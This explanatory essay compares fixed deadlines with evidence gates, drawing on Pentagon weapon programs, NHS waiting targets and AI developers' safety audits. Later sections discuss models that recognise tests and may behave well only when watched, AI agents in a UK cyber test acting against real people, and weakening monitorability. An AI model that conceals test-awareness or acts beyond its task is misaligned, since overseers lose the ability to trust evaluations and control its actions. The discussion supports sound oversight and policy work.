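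The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there are no required filings to review yet. On the same day, California's emergency services office must begin producing yearly summaries of the incidents developers report to it. The summaries will be anonymous, but outsiders should be able to compare them with the companies' own accounts.

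## When is a fixed date better than waiting for evidence?

A fixed date works best for safety work that people know how to do but keep putting off. In English hospitals, a strict time limit cut waits and probably saved lives, although some staff altered records to meet it. But a date is a poor reason to move a project to its next stage, because it can't make unfinished technology work, and the contracts or releases that follow are hard to undo. Nearly half of the Pentagon's five-year weapon programs began with technology that wasn't ready.

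### What a deadline does for safety work

Customers usually ask for new AI products, but often nobody is waiting for a safeguard. Without a deadline, a team can keep putting the safeguard off until after the next release, when the models are more capable. Anthropic therefore describes its Roadmap as a "forcing function", something that makes people do work they would otherwise postpone. Many of its safety goals need help from departments with different managers and priorities, and the company hopes a public goal will get them all to act at the same time.

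In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, credits the old policy with making the company's filters much harder to trick. Researchers had to invent better filters, and engineers had to fit them into the production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure that outside platforms selling Anthropic's models ran the same filters. Any of these people could have weakened the result by putting other work first, and Karnofsky thinks enough of them would have done so without a publicly declared goal.

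This is good evidence for public obligations but weaker evidence for calendar dates. The old policy required the filters once a model reached a threshold, so the real deadline was the release of the first such model. Karnofsky is also an Anthropic employee judging a policy he worked on, and he is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort.

Karnofsky is more critical of other parts of the old policy. On security, staff concentrated on a few prominent measures, such as limiting how fast data could leave the company's network, and he worries that they neglected many ordinary weaknesses. The next safety level would probably have required protection against government-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing development or slowing it drastically. Staff lost their sense of urgency because they could only gamble on long shots or make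 small improvements and hope that the requirement didn't come due. He concludes that a target should be "ambitious but achievable", comparing staff to a runner who goes faster chasing a personal record than a world record.

Dates also make delays visible. In its 2026 assessment, GAO found that only two major weapon programs had officially postponed their initial operational capability (the point at which the first units can use a weapon) by about a year or more. But eight others had postponed earlier steps, such as operational tests or production reviews. Because those steps had dates too, GAO could tell that the programs' final dates were doubtful. The Navy's Columbia-class submarine program, for example, has postponed its operational date by six months but estimates that the first boat is at least 18 months behind its contracted delivery.

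Six other major programs, most of them after long delays, had no current date for initial capability and were still working out a new one. Dropping a date nobody believes is more honest than keeping it, but Congress can't tell whether a program without a date is falling further behind. GAO's average of just over 12 years to deliver a weapon excludes these six programs.

Another problem with waiting for evidence is that it may never settle the question. Nine months after Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections as a precaution, and after a well-funded randomized trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic would still have been waiting to add filters if it had required proof of danger first, and it might still have been waiting to release the model if it had required proof of safety.

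### What the five-year programs delivered

Engineers can't solve a hard problem sooner just because a manager has picked a year. GAO found that 18 of 40 programs entered the Pentagon's five-year rapid route with immature technology, including some at readiness level 3 or 4. GAO generally considers a technology mature at level 7, or at level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult.

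Eleven programs started without identifying any critical technologies. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle program didn't identify its critical technologies until seven years after joining the rapid route, and several turned out to be immature.

Eight of the programs whose technology GAO tracked were still on the rapid route in 2026, and seven of them still had immature technology. Two hypersonic missile programs had delayed moving to the next stage by at least a year. The Air Force now expects new engines for the B-52 bomber to be first used 14 years after the rapid effort began. GAO gives these as examples and doesn't calculate an average delay, so they don't show how late a typical rapid program runs.

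A program can also finish within five years without delivering anything usable. The Navy ended the rapid phase of an air-launched hypersonic anti-ship missile program early, without a usable weapon, and the program has since been canceled. The start of the five years can also move. The XM30 joined the route in 2018, but the Pentagon counts its five years from 2021, when it first committed money to the program.

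The deadline can also reduce the evidence. Officials on one of the two delayed hypersonic programs, the Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile, told GAO there was "effectively zero margin left in the schedule", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines* (2026). The Air Force had already cut the planned test flights from seven to five. If one flight fails badly, the program probably won't complete all five in time. Officials consider the first three critical for deciding whether to buy the missile, so the Air Force might have to decide with results from little more than those three.

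A production decision also commits money before the test results are known. The Air Force decided in April 2026 to start producing the T-7 training jet, although most of its development testing will continue until April 2028. If testers find a serious fault in 2027, the Air Force may have to repair finished aircraft as well as change the design.

The F-15EX fighter did much better. It entered the rapid route with its critical technologies at level 7 or higher, and it reached full-rate production within five years. However, it is an updated version of a fighter that first flew in 1972, and programs with mature technology are often easier, so it might have been quick under any rules.

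GAO recommended that the Pentagon's rapid programs start only with mature technology or develop the immature parts separately, but it didn't ask the Pentagon to drop its five-year limit. The Pentagon agreed with the recommendation, which GAO still lists as open. Under current policy, the rapid route isn't for programs that mainly develop new technology, but managers may use it to mature a capability faster. GAO found that they often do this because they lack another route for getting new technology ready.

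### The Pentagon's decision to put schedule first

In November 2025, while GAO was working on that assessment, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a reform that puts schedule first. He said "speed" more than 25 times in a one-hour speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth* (2025). The Pentagon plans to score groups of programs partly on whether they meet schedule targets, and to pay companies extra for faster delivery. Michael Duffey, its acquisition chief, told reporters that officials now say "schedule, performance, cost" instead of putting cost first. But he said they also needed judgment and flexibility in balancing the three, Armed Forces Press reported.

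The argument for a fixed date is that an enemy won't wait for testing to finish. A draft of Hegseth's memo, obtained by Breaking Defense (2025), calls speed "the decisive factor in maintaining deterrence and warfighting advantage". A weapon that arrives after a war has started can't deter it, however well it works. Hegseth therefore wants the military to accept weapons that meet most of their requirements if they arrive sooner and are easier to upgrade. He also wants several companies to keep competing until production begins, so that a program doesn't depend on one company's technology.

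Part of this is sensible. Some Pentagon programs spent two years on the documents for one milestone, so the memo's move from "a culture of compliance to one of speed and execution" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *From Defense to Warfighting Acquisition*, 2025) could remove a lot of useless work. Accepting a simpler weapon is also an honest way to keep a date, if its users know what is missing. GAO similarly advises programs to deliver a basic useful version first and leave immature technology for later, but 14 of the 23 rapid programs it reviewed had no plan to develop such a version. If a program can't reduce what it delivers, managers who have to keep the date will be tempted to cut testing.

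Under the draft memo, every board and review would also have to justify its existence by showing how it speeds up delivery. A review that keeps a faulty missile out of production would pass this test only if officials counted the time saved on later repairs. A safety review might fail even if it had prevented an accident, because nobody can put an accident that didn't happen on a scorecard. This wording may not have survived past the draft.

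Skeptics quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine worry that the military will buy systems that never mature as expected, or pay for more programs than it needs. The reform includes some protection against this. According to GAO, the accompanying strategy says that every program should use technology readiness assessments to manage risks, and that rapid programs should have plans for maturing their technology.

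GAO's figures mostly cover programs that began before the reform, so they can't show whether it is working. But they include programs from a similar Pentagon effort, which set a five-year limit without firmly requiring mature technology at the start. Many of those programs went ahead with less evidence and were no faster.

### The F-35's late approval

A gate that waits for evidence can also fail if the work it is supposed to control goes ahead anyway. The F-35 had to complete its operational tests before the Pentagon decided on full-rate production, a decision planned for December 2019. The last tests depended on a simulator in which pilots could face more enemy aircraft and more advanced air defenses than any test range could provide. The simulator wasn't ready, so the Pentagon postponed the decision several times. Testers finished the simulated missions in September 2023, and the Pentagon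 approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years late.

Officials therefore waited for the evidence, though the same program's review board had downgraded 19 defects in 2018. Lockheed Martin kept building aircraft while they waited. It had delivered nearly 500 by the end of 2019 and nearly 1,000 by the time of the decision. In some of those years it delivered more than 140, not far below the planned maximum of 156, while production was still classed as "low-rate initial production".

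The tests were still useful for planning upgrades and tactics, and the approval made it easier to sign contracts covering several years. But the approval hardly changed the number of aircraft Lockheed was building. The delay had also made a bad result more expensive, because a serious fault found in 2024 could have required repairs to about twice as many aircraft as one found in 2019. Postponing a decision reduces risk only if the commitments that depend on it also stop.

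An AI company would have a similar problem if it delayed a public release to finish a safety test while its own staff were already using the model for important work. The delay would protect the public from some kinds of misuse but would do nothing about sabotage or mistakes inside the company.

### Four hours in an English emergency department

English hospitals provide better evidence for deadlines. From 2001, the government published a star rating for each NHS trust (a public body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other services), based on about 50 kinds of targets. Managers with bad results risked losing their jobs. One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in the emergency department.

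Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, found large improvements in the official figures. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using the departments. Waits for planned treatment also fell. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for admission to a hospital, compared with 10 percent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. Those countries had no star ratings, and their waits generally didn't improve.

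The same study describes widespread gaming. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until staff could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which may have delayed help for other emergencies. Others brought in extra staff or canceled operations during the weeks when the government was measuring. A rule that patients needed a bed within 12 hours led one hospital trust to put trolleys in hallways and call them beds. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years.

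Patients also remembered longer waits than the hospitals recorded. In 2004/05, official figures showed 96 percent of patients being seen within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had been. Two years earlier, 69 percent had said so. Memory is unreliable, but the increase suggests that some of the improvement was real. Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much, because nobody had systematically checked the data.

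Later research on the four-hour target suggests that a deadline can distort people's decisions and still do more good than harm. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) used the unusual number of patients who left emergency departments just before four hours, a pattern Bevan and Hood had listed among the signs of gaming, to estimate what would have happened without the target. Gruber and colleagues found that it shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes and reduced deaths by 14 percent. Doctors also treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to the hospital, but the 2018 version of the study concluded that the fall in deaths was probably due to the shorter waits.

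That may change over time, since *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target*, a study of a similar policy, found that hospitals got better at gaming the target the longer it was in place. The study attributes the gaming more to senior managers' strategies than to the morals of individual doctors and nurses.

The ambulance figures are also relevant to how much pressure a date needs. From 1996, English ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Several years later, some still reached only about 40 percent in that time. Once the target counted heavily toward star ratings, performance jumped, and by the end of the first year even the worst service reached nearly 70 percent. But a third of the services had also "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes.

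Anthropic's Roadmap has no such penalties. Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and bad performance reviews to be enough. The experience of the ambulance services suggests this may be optimistic, since a target with few consequences achieved little there. Stronger consequences improved service but also led to false records. Anthropic has met most of its dated goals so far, but it chose goals it thought it could achieve.

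Hospitals had some advantages that AI developers often lack. Waiting can itself harm an emergency patient, so shortening the wait helps directly. Hospitals also knew how to see patients faster, and they treated so many that researchers could later measure the effect on deaths. Some AI safety work is similar, such as fixing a known security hole or reporting an incident to the authorities. Working out whether a new model would deceive its developers is different, because nobody yet knows how long a reliable answer would take.

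### How much is a delay worth?

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of serious failure if its developers release it now, and a 4 percent chance if they wait for more testing and repairs. A failure would cost 100 units, in money or any other common measure of harm. The benefit of waiting is the reduction in risk multiplied by the cost of failure:

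(0.10 − 0.04) × 100 = 6 units

The developers should wait if the loss from delay is less than 6 units, and release the system if it is more. The loss includes missed sales and the good the system would have done in the meantime.

The value of waiting usually shrinks as the easy problems run out. In this example, each month of delay costs 1 unit.

| Delay | Chance of failure | Expected cost of failure | Cost of delay | Total |
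|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 months | 4% | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 months | 3% | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 12 months | 2% | 2 | 12 | 14 |

Waiting three months is the best of these choices. Waiting six months is still better than releasing the system immediately, but waiting a year is worse. The developers should therefore delay the release, but not until they have removed every doubt.

The calculation holds only if someone acts on the evidence. Testing might reduce the risk from 10 to 4 percent because it finds six out of every ten serious faults, which the developers then fix. If they would release the system unchanged whatever the test found, the risk stays at 10 percent and the delay has no benefit.

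The value of waiting also depends on whether developers can undo the decision. If they could withdraw a faulty system quickly and limit the damage to 20 units, waiting would be worth only 0.06 × 20 = 1.2 units. A fixed starting date may be fine for a small trial that they can stop at any time. If they publish a model's weights, they can't get them back, so the damage could be the full 100 units.

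The person deciding may also bear only part of the loss from a failure. Suppose the delay costs a company 3 units, and a failure would cost it 20 units and everyone else 80. Waiting is worth 6 units to society, which is more than the delay costs, but only 1.2 to the company. The company would lose money by waiting, so it could calculate correctly and still release the system too early.

The numbers may be little better than guesses. If more testing would reduce the risk only to 8 percent, waiting is worth 2 units instead of 6. If instead a failure would cost 1,000 units, waiting is worth 60. The Pentagon has decades of records from which to estimate delays and repair costs. Nobody has a comparable record of AI disasters, so an answer of exactly 6 units would be false precision. An average may also be the wrong basis for the decision when a failure could kill so many people that society couldn't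 recover.

### Rivals who do not wait

The calculation also leaves out what competitors do during the delay. Suppose that if one developer waits, a less careful rival takes the lead, and this adds 4 percentage points to the chance that the rival causes a disaster of the same size. The delay still prevents 6 units of expected harm, but it adds 4 elsewhere, so the net benefit is 2. If the rival's risk rose by 7 points instead, waiting would do more harm than good, even before counting other losses from the delay.

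Karnofsky argues against promising to pause. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and that a company pausing without convincing evidence of danger would just look alarmist. He doesn't rule out pausing, but he thinks nobody can specify the right circumstances in advance.

A developer's argument that it should not wait because its rivals will release anyway is hard to check and very convenient for the developer. It can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each release a system with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If both wait until each system's risk is 4 percent, the chance falls to about 8 percent. But each may refuse to wait because it expects the other to go ahead, which can leave both with the higher risk. A law could prevent this by holding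 both to the same date for finishing the safeguards or the same standard of evidence for release.

The Pentagon's argument about deterrence has the same form, but officials in its rapid programs who let an immature missile through a gate didn't necessarily get a working missile any sooner. An AI developer that skips a safety test usually gets its product out sooner, because the model already works and only the safeguards are unfinished. Competition therefore gives AI developers a stronger reason to pass a gate early than it gave the Pentagon, and the record of failed weapon programs may do little to discourage them.

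When METR first promoted policies like Anthropic's in 2023, it suggested that a company could cite reckless rivals as a reason to continue, but only if it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, now thinks that wording was too strong, because the evidence may stay ambiguous for a long time. Under the 2026 policy, if Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain in its risk report how its abilities and safeguards compare with its competitors', and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. That at least gives outsiders an argument to examine, though they may not be able to see the evidence about Anthropic or its competitors.

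## How can a plan keep a gate tied to evidence?

A plan can keep a gate tied to evidence if the people writing it decide early what evidence they need, who will judge it and what happens if it doesn't arrive. Governments and AI developers have tried several rules for doing this, and each has a known weakness. The most important rule is to use an assessor who doesn't answer to whoever owns the schedule, but such an assessor is easy to undermine. In 2025 the US defense secretary shrank the Pentagon's independent test office without changing its legal powers. AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, but even with that access, evaluators can't yet show that a model is safe if it behaves well because it detects signs of a test.

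### Rules for the work before the date

The first rule is to set the exit criteria before the people writing them know which result they will want. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organization that tests AI models, did this after AI agents in one of its cyber tests took action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of its test design. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), which the institute published on October 1, reports that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing.

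Anyone can compare the two lists. But the institute decided for itself that it had passed, and the third criterion is vague, since the people doing a "reassessment" decide when it is finished. Criteria written early can also turn out to be wrong, so a plan needs an honest way to change them.

A plan should also give credit only for approved work. When the Navy stopped counting unapproved frigate documents, its reported progress fell to a more believable figure. But this rule moves the pressure from the people who write the documents to the people who approve them. A shipbuilder can no longer get credit just for submitting an empty document, but it still benefits if an engineer approves one too soon, so the engineer has to be able to refuse without being penalized.

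The file should be short enough for the decision authority to read. With files this short, a few classified weapon programs got through a milestone in about two months. But a plan can also require too little information. By March 2019 the military services had started 35 unclassified programs on the Pentagon's rapid route, which exempts them from most of the usual policies. GAO's *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2019) found that the Pentagon had not fully worked out what information it needed to choose these programs or measure their performance. One way to decide which documents to keep is to include only those for which someone can think of a possible finding that would keep the gate shut.

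### Rules for the date and afterwards

A date can be useful if it forces a public decision rather than a pass. On that day, the decision authority has to announce that the project has passed, that it hasn't, or that it is going ahead under a waiver. Anthropic's January 2027 goal on the pace of AI development works a little like this, because the company must publish either a proposal or its reasons for not publishing one. But an announcement takes little effort, and the reasons given can be weak.

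So the plan also needs to state a default that takes effect if the evidence is missing or nobody decides. The US government's 2024 rules for agencies set a strict default, to stop using the AI system, but agencies got extensions for more than half of the uses it covered.

The burden of a default should fall on whoever could have prevented it. If an AI developer can't sell a model until its audit is finished, the developer has a reason to start the audit early. The European Commission's proposed trigger for its high-risk AI rules did this less well, because its final dates would have put the burden of late standards on companies that were mostly not responsible for the delay.

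When a plan changes, its owners should date and explain the change and keep the old wording accessible. Anthropic does this with its Roadmap, but a log only shows that a goal was weakened and doesn't prevent it. Anthropic retired its only dated alignment goal in a log entry that gave reasons, and no rule prevented this. A stricter version would apply new wording only to the next model, so that nobody could rewrite a test that the current model has yet to pass.

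The last rule is that evidence should expire. A readiness assessment describes a technology at one point in time and, as GAO warns, does not eliminate the risk. A company might audit a model in March, train it further in April and release it in May based on the March audit. It is hard to decide how much change should require new tests. If every small update does, testers will spend their time repeating tests, as Anthropic's did when its policy required a full round every three months. But a developer that has to retest only after "significant" changes will tend to judge its own changes insignificant. It helps to list in advance the changes that require retesting.

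### The Pentagon's independent test director

The remaining rule is that the assessor shouldn't answer to whoever owns the schedule. The Pentagon's best-known assessor of this kind is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work under realistic combat conditions. Congress created the post in 1983, largely because it didn't trust the military services to evaluate their own weapons.

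As the law stood in early 2025, the president appointed the director with the Senate's approval. The director reported to the Secretary of Defense, not to the officials who buy weapons, and had a right to see test data. The director had to approve the test plan before a major program began operational tests. Before the program could move to full-rate production, the director also had to report to the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon worked.

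The director can't stop production, however, because the Secretary can approve a weapon despite a bad report. The office's influence comes mostly from making its findings available to Congress. On the F-35, the director had already called the bomb-coordinate defect a serious concern when the review board downgraded it. His report didn't prevent the downgrade, but it is one reason outsiders could later see that the decision was questionable.

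The law did not protect the size of the office. Military Times (2025) reported that in May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that he had chosen the Navy's deputy for test and evaluation, Carroll Quade, to perform the director's duties. Quade knew the subject, but he came from one of the services whose weapons the office evaluates.

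A year later, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. The office had also cut the number of programs it oversees, for several reasons. GAO's auditors warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" (quoted in Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). If nobody has time to find a fault, soldiers won't know they need to work around it.

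GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises two questions for Congress: whether the director has enough authority over the office's own staffing, and whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee rapid and classified programs. Rapid programs have the tightest schedules, so they probably need an independent tester most.

In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded answers from Hegseth. The testing office had removed all its public reports from its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). In their letter, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), they called the staff cuts "costly and reckless". Both are Democrats, and Hegseth serves a Republican president, but the nonpartisan GAO had reached much the same conclusion about the testing office's capacity.

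Hegseth made the cuts by memo, under the existing law. A plan that relies on an independent assessor therefore has to guarantee the assessor's budget and right to publish, as well as its official title.

### Independent technical risk assessments

Congress added an earlier check in its defense law for 2017. The Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering must conduct or approve an *independent technical risk assessment* of each major program before Milestones A and B and before each production decision. The assessors look for technologies and manufacturing processes that still need work. They repeat the assessment at each gate, so a program can't reach production on a good Milestone A result alone.

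Meanwhile, Congress was moving decisions closer to the programs. By March 2019, according to GAO, the military services held milestone decision authority for 80 of 89 major programs, substantially more than before the reform. The assessment meant someone outside the service that wanted the weapon would still give a technical opinion.

But the opinion is only advice, and the under secretary can delegate the work. By March 2019 the office had done eight assessments and handed a ninth, on an infrared sensor, to the Navy, although it still approved the result. A working group was deciding when to delegate more. If the services end up doing most of the assessments on their own weapons, the assessments will be much less independent. GAO also found that the Secretary's office and the services still disagreed about who was responsible for overseeing what.

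### Outsiders who check AI developers

AI developers have no test director, so outside checks have depended mainly on organizations the developers invite. METR reviewed the part about automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", along with larger problems. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

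A gate needs separate answers on whether the conclusion is right and whether the evidence establishes it. A company that passes on weak evidence because its conclusion happened to be right may learn that such evidence is good enough.

The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's skill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the METR review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But under those terms, readers who see a favorable review can't tell whether the company has blocked an unfavorable one. METR's November review described better terms, under which Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and say whether any finding depended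 significantly on the missing material.

An evaluator can also examine several companies at once. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on risks from AI agents working inside the companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The assessment covered a fixed month and wasn't tied to any company's launch.

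Government institutes don't need a developer's money. The UK institute tests some models before their release and can tell ministers what it finds. But it is a research organization, not a regulator, so a bad result doesn't by itself delay a release.

### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators have roughly the access of an employee and can start work long before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a model can do damage inside the company long before customers see it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model alone can't reveal that. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion,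 but the argument about internal use is hard to dispute.

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained, follow decisions about it, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. Six METR employees began similar work in October and received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

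Anthropic's policy proposal on embedded evaluators, due on December 15, is supposed to cover their funding, access and independence. Those are the right subjects, but an evaluator could have all three and still have no effect on a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions. A useful proposal would also specify what a company must do when its evaluator finds that a safety claim is false.

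### An alignment audit, rewritten as a gate

Suppose an AI developer announces the milestone "alignment audit complete by July 1, 2027". This doesn't define what counts as an audit, who would do it or what would happen if it went badly, so the company could meet it by asking two employees to write a report in June. The table shows the milestone rewritten as a full gate, with illustrative numbers.

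| Part of the gate | Wording |
|---|---|
| What it controls | Until the new model passes, the company may not sell it, or let it work on research systems unless a person approves each important action |
| First criterion | The auditors find at least 80 percent of the flaws that another outside team has planted in copies of the model, with 50 flaws in each attempt and all attempts counted together |
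| Second criterion | The model shows no serious misbehavior in at least 300 realistic tests in which it gives no sign of suspecting a test |
| Assessor | An outside team, hired by the board in January and paid in advance, which alone can rate the seriousness of a problem and gets the finished model by May 6 |
| Decision authority | The board, without anyone responsible for the launch |
| July 1, 2027 | The board publishes a pass, a refusal or a waiver, along with the auditors' own summary and a note of any redactions |
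| Default | If the audit is incomplete or the board publishes nothing, the model has not passed |
| Changes | The company dates and explains each change, keeps the old wording public and applies the new wording only to the next model |
| Expiry | A pass ends after six months, or sooner if the company trains the model further or gives it new kinds of access |
| Documents | The audit report and the board's decision |

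The first criterion tests whether the auditors can find flaws planted on purpose. If they can't, their failure to find natural flaws is weak evidence that there are none. A team that finds exactly 40 of 50 planted flaws might still have a true detection rate for such flaws anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent.

A plan should also count every attempt, because a team can pass by luck. A team that finds only 70 percent of planted flaws on average has about an 8 percent chance of finding 40 or more out of 50. If it could try five times, with new flaws each time, and report only its best result, its chance of passing would be 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34 percent. Combining the results of all attempts makes it harder to pass by retrying.

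The second criterion uses 300 tests because a model that misbehaved 1 percent of the time would pass all of them only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). If the model suspects nine out of ten tests, the auditors will need about 3,000 tests to get 300 that count. They may not manage that in eight weeks. If they don't, the gate stays shut on July 1, but the company can finish the work and ask again later.

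### Which tricks still work

The next table tries the six methods from the weapon programs on this gate, followed by three that suit AI developers.

| Method | What the company might try | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for submission | Hand in an unfinished audit report on June 30 | No, because an incomplete audit isn't a pass |
| Reclassifying defects | Call a serious problem minor | Only if the auditors give in |
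| Narrowing the scope | Describe the new model as an update of an old one | Often |
| Splitting the milestone | Finish "phase 1" and announce success | Only as publicity, since the model stays restricted |
| Moving work past the gate | Promise to run the remaining tests after launch | Only with a waiver |
| Waiver | Go ahead and admit the gap | Yes, in public |
| Squeezing the tests | Give the auditors the model in late June | No, because the delay costs the company |
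| Rewriting the criteria | Lower the pass mark from 80 to 60 percent in June | Not for this model, but it works for the next |
| Using the model internally | Let staff approve its actions without reading them | Often |

The two that often work depend on what ordinary words mean. A company can always argue about what makes a model "new", and an employee who approves 400 actions an hour is not really supervising any of them. The board could close part of the gap by letting the auditors decide what counts as new and by having them sample the approvals. But giving the auditors more power would also give the company more reason to choose agreeable ones.

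The board should still be able to grant waivers, because it would need some way to go ahead if a delay were clearly more dangerous than a release. A waiver also leaves the failed result on record. But the board might end up signing one for every model, and publishing a running count of waivers would at least make that habit visible.

The company could also abolish the gate, since the company wrote it. It could make that harder by putting the gate in the safety framework that California requires it to follow. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to justify the change publicly, and the state could sue if the company ignored the gate instead.

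### Evaluators under a company's influence

A company that pays its evaluators and controls their access has many ways to influence what they say. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Accenture could survive without the evaluation fees, but it relies on Claude for its own work and helps clients adopt AI, so it may not want to publish an alarming report about Claude. A month after naming Accenture, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. It is hard to see how Accenture fully meets the condition on operational dependence.

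Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and that it is paying evaluators directly because neither source exists yet. A pooled fund would keep any single developer from punishing an evaluator by cutting its budget. A government that funds an evaluator could still cut it, as happened to the Pentagon's test office.

Access is the harder problem. When a committee of the UK Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's November report on AI-driven research, the company declined to provide the missing material. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Both the reason and the admission are fair. A legislature could partly solve this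 by having a few officials with security clearance read the full report, as is done with military secrets. Within a gate, the simplest protection is to make not passing the default, so that a company that refuses its auditors access doesn't pass.

### Rivals without a gate

One developer's gate doesn't bind any other, so while a company keeps a model restricted, a rival may sell a similar one. Some companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which, according to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. That gives rivals a shared commitment, but working with an evaluator doesn't commit them to wait for one before releasing a model.

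A plan can make a delay less damaging by limiting what the gate blocks. The gate in the table still lets the company train models and use the new one under supervision, so a few weeks' delay would do less damage than a full pause. If a rival's release changed the board's mind, the board would have to say so in the waiver, and others could check whether the rival's model was comparable. These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. When a lead is worth billions of dollars, a gate is likely to hold only if a law applies it to every leading developer, and neither the United States nor the EU has such a law.

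### Models that suspect a test

The most serious objection is that the evidence itself can mislead, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is testing it can get the same score as one that always behaves well. In its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it thought the model's ability to recognize tests might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that the assessment had missed, which suggested that it might have missed more.

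The problem seems to be growing. The AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Some models now often consider, while they work, that they may be under test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than the team had expected.

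This weakens the second criterion of the rewritten gate, because the auditors can discard only the tests in which they notice the model's suspicion. A model that suspected a test but didn't show it would pass. The planted flaws help a little because they measure the auditors' skill rather than the model's behavior, but natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Evaluators who can see how a model behaves in everyday work inside the company also have evidence from outside staged tests.

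Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" AI safety is premature. Companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Good scores on alignment tests may show only that training taught the model to do well on them. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence, since the field can't develop standards if it has to rely on private judgments.

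Apollo Research would instead start by having developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators would then try to verify or falsify. Both approaches make sense because some claims are much harder to check than others. An embedded evaluator could check today whether a company's monitors cover everything a model does on the company's research systems, but nobody can reliably check whether the model would deceive the company if it were sure of getting away with it. If a board wants to go ahead without that answer, it should sign a waiver, because people would take a pass to mean that the auditors had found one.
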